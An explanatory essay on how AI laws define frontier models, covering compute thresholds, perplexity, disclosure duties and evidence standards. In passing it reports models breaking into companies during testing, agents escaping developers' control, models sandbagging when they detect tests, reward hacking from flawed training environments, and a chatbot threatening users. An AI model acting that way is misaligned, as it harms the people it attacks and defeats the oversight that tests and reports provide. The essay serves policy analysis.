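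On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. Both are old legal claims that don't depend on a compute threshold or a number of deaths. He wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

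Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. No court has tested this yet. If it is true, legislators who relied on the company's public statements knew about a third of the cases at most. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

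### Accurate, early, or wrong in kind

Anthropic's warning about Mythos was accurate about exploiting flaws, but its claims about finding them are unproven. Amodei's warning about biology was right about expert knowledge, but the best trial so far suggests it was premature about practical ability. People who dismissed such risks as "science fiction" were wrong about hacking, though Wiener overstates the case when he says the critics were simply wrong. The catastrophes SB 1047 aimed to prevent have not happened.

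Amodei was most wrong about the order in which risks would arrive. He told senators that most AI systems were passive and only conversed with users. He listed loss of control last, as a long-term risk, and gave no date for it. He thought long-term risks were too abstract to legislate on directly and suggested practising on nearer-term ones. But by the end of the period he had given for biological misuse, models were breaking into companies without a human choosing the target. He had, however, also asked for safety tests to measure whether autonomous systems could escape control.

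He and most legislators assumed that testing was the precaution and that the danger came later, from a criminal using a released product. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. An evaluator's mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. SB 53 reflects the same assumption. It requires developers to publish a safety report when they deploy a new model, but giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment.

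## How can a law be written so that a wrong description does less damage?

Drafters of AI laws have to describe systems that nobody has built yet, so some of their descriptions will be wrong. But the drafters can decide who may correct the law later, how long a correction takes, and what information those people will have.

### Measuring a model against the best ones

Article 3(64) of the European Union's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" without a number, as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A general-purpose model with such capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class. The definition will still cover the best model of 2028 even if somebody trains it with a hundredth of today's compute. Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation offers the definition as an example for American legislators.

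This guards against a bad proxy, but the definition isn't tied to danger. Suppose one of the best models of 2026 can guide a novice through making a pathogen. By 2028 it falls far short of the most advanced models, but it would still give the novice exactly the same help. If it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act still presumes that it poses systemic risk. But its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it is inferior to the leading models, which gets easier every year.

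Officials also have to know what the best models can do, and companies keep some of them private. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a chart OpenAI published in November 2026, on which an unreleased model was already ahead of GPT-6.2. A regulator who knew only the public models would set the standard too low, which would at least cover more models.

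The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) lets it do so by delegated act, a binding rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The threshold was still 10^25 in August 2026. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, such as a small model distilled from a much larger one. Designation is precise but slow, because officials have to find the model, gather evidence about it and defend the decision if the developer disputes it.

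Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act is still too rigid and freezes its categories too early. She recalls a Cambridge talk in which Stuart Russell used "general-purpose AI" for a model that could quickly learn to behave well in any task, which is closer to AGI than to the Act's meaning. Her criticism is right about the term "general-purpose", because only the EU's legislators can amend its definition, but it is less fair to the systemic-risk threshold, which the Commission can change. She wants multidisciplinary bodies to monitor the technology and revise the categories repeatedly. Some of that flexibility would make planning harder for companies, which plan training runs far ahead and need to know which rules will apply.

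### A review that can only recommend

California's SB 53 leaves revision to the Legislature, and the state's technology department can only recommend changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*. An earlier version of the bill was more flexible because it let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly committee's analysis of September 2025 lists the removal of that power among the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

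| Text | Who can change the definition | What legislators still decide |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, every year, by regulation | Nothing, unless they pass a new law |
| SB 53, earlier version | The Attorney General, by regulation | Nothing, unless they pass a new law |
| SB 53, as enacted | The Legislature, by a new law | Everything, after reading the department's report |
| EU AI Act, compute figure | The Commission, by delegated act | Whether to object |

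The vetoed *SB 1047* would have required the agency to issue its first updated definition by 1 January 2027, the day the first recommendation is due under SB 53. If the department recommends a new figure that day, and the Legislature passes it in the ordinary way during 2027, the figure will apply from January 2028. If efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year, as estimated, a figure that was right when recommended would be three to six times too high when it took effect. An urgency bill would avoid the wait, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

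The delay is defensible because the definition determines which companies face penalties, and many people would rather have elected legislators make that decision. Officials with the power to lower a threshold when new evidence appears could also be lobbied into raising it.

The department also has to decide whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Covering only the leading models requires a threshold that rises as training runs grow, but covering every model above a fixed level of danger requires one that falls as training becomes more efficient, so no single figure can do both. SB 53's instruction to keep the definition at the frontier suggests raising the threshold, yet some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less compute than the current one.

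### Covering companies instead of models

A law can apply to developers of a certain kind, so that it doesn't have to describe their models. If it covered every model from any company above a certain size, it wouldn't matter whether legislators had understood what makes a model dangerous. It would cover the smaller Claude models and the non-frontier model involved in one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

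SB 53's $500 million revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold, so it can't bring in a developer that the compute threshold wrongly leaves out. If the law joined the two tests with "or", it would cover any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and any company with more than $500 million in revenue that trained foundation models at all. But then a supermarket chain that trained a small language model to suggest recipes would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A low compute floor, perhaps 10^24 operations, would exclude most such cases.

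Revenue is also a doubtful measure of resources. SB 53, in the text on AGORA, counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors but sells nothing would have to produce only the short transparency report required of smaller frontier developers. A company whose revenue grew from $100 million to $900 million in 2027 would not become "large" until 2028. The committee that summarised the bill wanted to reach "the most powerful and expensive models", and spending on AI would fit that aim better than revenue. The department may recommend changes to this definition too, so that it covers "well-resourced" developers.

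### Letting an agency define the dangerous abilities

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to write a "dynamic definition" of frontier models based on the capabilities relevant to the risks, and to update it regularly. She doesn't specify the tests, but the agency could, for example, publish a set of hacking tasks and a set of laboratory problems, with a minimum score for each that makes a model count as frontier. A distilled model that reached either score would be covered even if its training had used very little compute, and a huge model that reached neither would be exempt.

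Having the agency measure the ability itself is the most direct answer to a misdescribed proxy. But a developer can't know its model's test scores until the model exists, so it can't be certain beforehand whether the law will apply. A definition like Maldonado's would therefore do badly on SB 53's criteria for revising its own definition, which favour early and simple answers. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and one that performs below its real ability in the tests could fall outside the law.

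The agency would have to be competent and independent. Maldonado proposes that it consult the private sector, which has the expertise but also an interest in a narrow definition. The center belongs to the executive branch, whose public view of AI risk changed from "hoax" to "guardrails" within two months in 2026. The next administration could also quickly loosen anything the agency had tightened.

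A capability test therefore works best when applied only to models above a low compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler proposed. The law would then exempt harmless models above the threshold, although it would still miss dangerous ones below it.

### Perplexity as a substitute for compute

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. He therefore proposes a different measure, in which companies compare how well their models predict text.

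The usual measure is perplexity. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn, giving them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The probabilities multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both fall as the model improves. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

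As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss has one clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm, even if the training run is no larger.

Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, gives the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from AECI, an index Anthropic uses internally.

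| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models' scores differ by ten points, although their losses are nearly the same. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored twelve points higher. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern in OpenAI's chart, where loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Under a law based on loss, the arrival of reasoning models would have counted as little change.

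Kaplan's next objection is that companies can game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thinks a developer could adjust its training to make the number worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost. Outsiders also couldn't compare the numbers from honest developers, because a model that splits text into longer tokens has a harder guess each time and so a higher loss per token on the same text. A government could reduce this problem by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. It would still have no good way to deal with a company that deliberately left more of the learning to the later stage.

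This also worries Kaplan on safety grounds. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on simulated tasks, and if a badly built task rewards a shortcut, the model learns it. Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

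The objections are strong, although Anthropic is judging a rival's proposal by Anthropic's own index, which outsiders can't check. The incentive to shift effort is easy to see, regardless of who points it out. SB 53's compute threshold avoids that incentive because it also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would track loss together with three other things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also considers monitoring and AI's share of the development work at least as important as the usual performance measures. These are better things to track, but much harder to write a statute around. Even Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in support of OpenAI's publication, calls perplexity a natural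 metric for many possible schemes, which is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient. A legislator who heard that perplexity measures intelligence and wrote it into a bill would repeat the mistake that others made with compute.

### Duties that produce evidence

A law can also require companies to disclose information that would reveal the law's errors. Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, call this approach "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The report recommends this as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench a bad policy and waiting may expose people to serious harm.

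Under SB 53, large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally, in addition to the published safety frameworks and the incident reports. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incident reports, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. If legislators have a wrong idea of how often models deceive their developers, these summaries should eventually correct it.

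The act relies much more on trust than on verification. To satisfy opponents, legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030. In the same round of changes, they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which helps explain why the Hugging Face attack never had to be reported to the state. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller incident reporting, and they call the act a first step. The state is also competing with AI companies for the small group of people who can check the companies' work. More than one contributor to Ziosi and colleagues' report has since moved to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and one has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

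The compute threshold also determines whose evidence the state receives. If dangerous models fall below 10^26 operations, nobody has to report on them, and the reviewers who might lower the threshold will see little reason to. Frontier developers don't even have to disclose how much compute they used, because SB 53 requires a transparency report to include a model's languages and release date but not its training compute. The public learned from Kaplan's voluntary disclosure that most of 2026's Claude models were below the threshold.

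The law could require any developer that trains a model using more than, say, 10^25 operations to report the total and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities to the state, with no further duties. This would take little work, and the department could use the reports when it reviews the threshold.

Outsiders could also gather evidence inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with access like an employee's among five principles for a federal law. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Embedded evaluators can notice risks that no reporting form mentions, but they may hesitate to publish them if they depend on the company's goodwill.

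### Does the evidence have to come first?

Critics of AI legislation often argue that rules should follow proven harm. During the fight over SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and Governor Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado wanted new rules only once people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen academics, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, asked more narrowly that risks meet a high standard of evidence before legislators adopt "highly committal" policies.

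The case for waiting to legislate is serious because people have misdescribed AI so often. A legislature that had acted on Senator Murphy's tweet would have based its law on the mistaken idea that a machine decided to teach itself chemistry. Rules also tend to remain in force after the reasons for them have gone.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and past safety can't rule out an unprecedented failure. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it broke apart.

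Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules limit how they do it, such as a duty to document tests. In the food industry, ingredient bans are substantive rules and nutrition labels are process rules. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule at once, because the process rule would produce the missing evidence.

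The same distinction supports their defence of compute thresholds. A badly placed threshold matters a great deal if crossing it means a ban, but if crossing it only means registering with the government, they see unnecessary paperwork as the worst result. They call that burden practically negligible. This is an understatement for a small developer that has to hire a lawyer, but the burden is certainly smaller than the harm from a mistaken ban. Their defence has the same weakness as Heim and Koessler's, since a threshold set too high misses the models below it.

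The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues object to highly committal policies, and a disclosure duty isn't one. They too called for incident reporting, a registry and evaluations, though they didn't specify what regulators should do. On that reading, Newsom was fairly consistent when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care and a shutdown requirement, and signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should be enough to go beyond disclosure, and Casper and colleagues don't settle this.

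The weakest part of the paper is its comparison with tobacco. It has three unlabelled quotations for the reader to match to the debates over smoking, climate and AI. The quotations are strikingly similar, but tobacco companies were denying the harm of a product that was already killing people, and a similar sentence can be true in one debate and false in another. The paper's complaint about conflicts of interest is more useful. Five of the seventeen academics had ties to AI companies that their article didn't disclose.

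Casper and colleagues listed fifteen process rules and, as of February 2025, credited the EU with nine in full and the United States with one. SB 53 has since added several in California, including incident reports and whistleblower protection, but it omitted their proposals for a register of models and for reports on compute. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents out of more than 80. If a court accepts that allegation, it would be a good example of the selective disclosure they warned about.

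### Advisers of the legislature's own

Evidence is of little use to legislators who can't judge it. Congress once had an office to help with this, the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972. Its staff studied technical questions for committees, and its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. Congress had to judge claims about a machine that didn't exist, much as senators now do with superintelligence. The physicist Ashton Carter, writing for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1984, concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. Congress kept funding the research, but its members had an assessment from someone who wasn't selling the system.

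Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, which saved about $20 million a year. Critics had complained that its reports arrived too late, since a full study could take more than a year. Such delays would be worse now, because a description of what AI can do may be out of date within months. A small staff that answered a committee's questions in days would suit AI better than the old office would.

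In-house advice can be wrong. California legislators' own committees prepared the briefing that credited a British institute with Anthropic's own claim about Mythos. But many of the errors that reached legislators were easy to catch. For example, a machine learning researcher on the Senate's staff could have told the senators before Casado's forum ended that the "black box" problem was unsolved.
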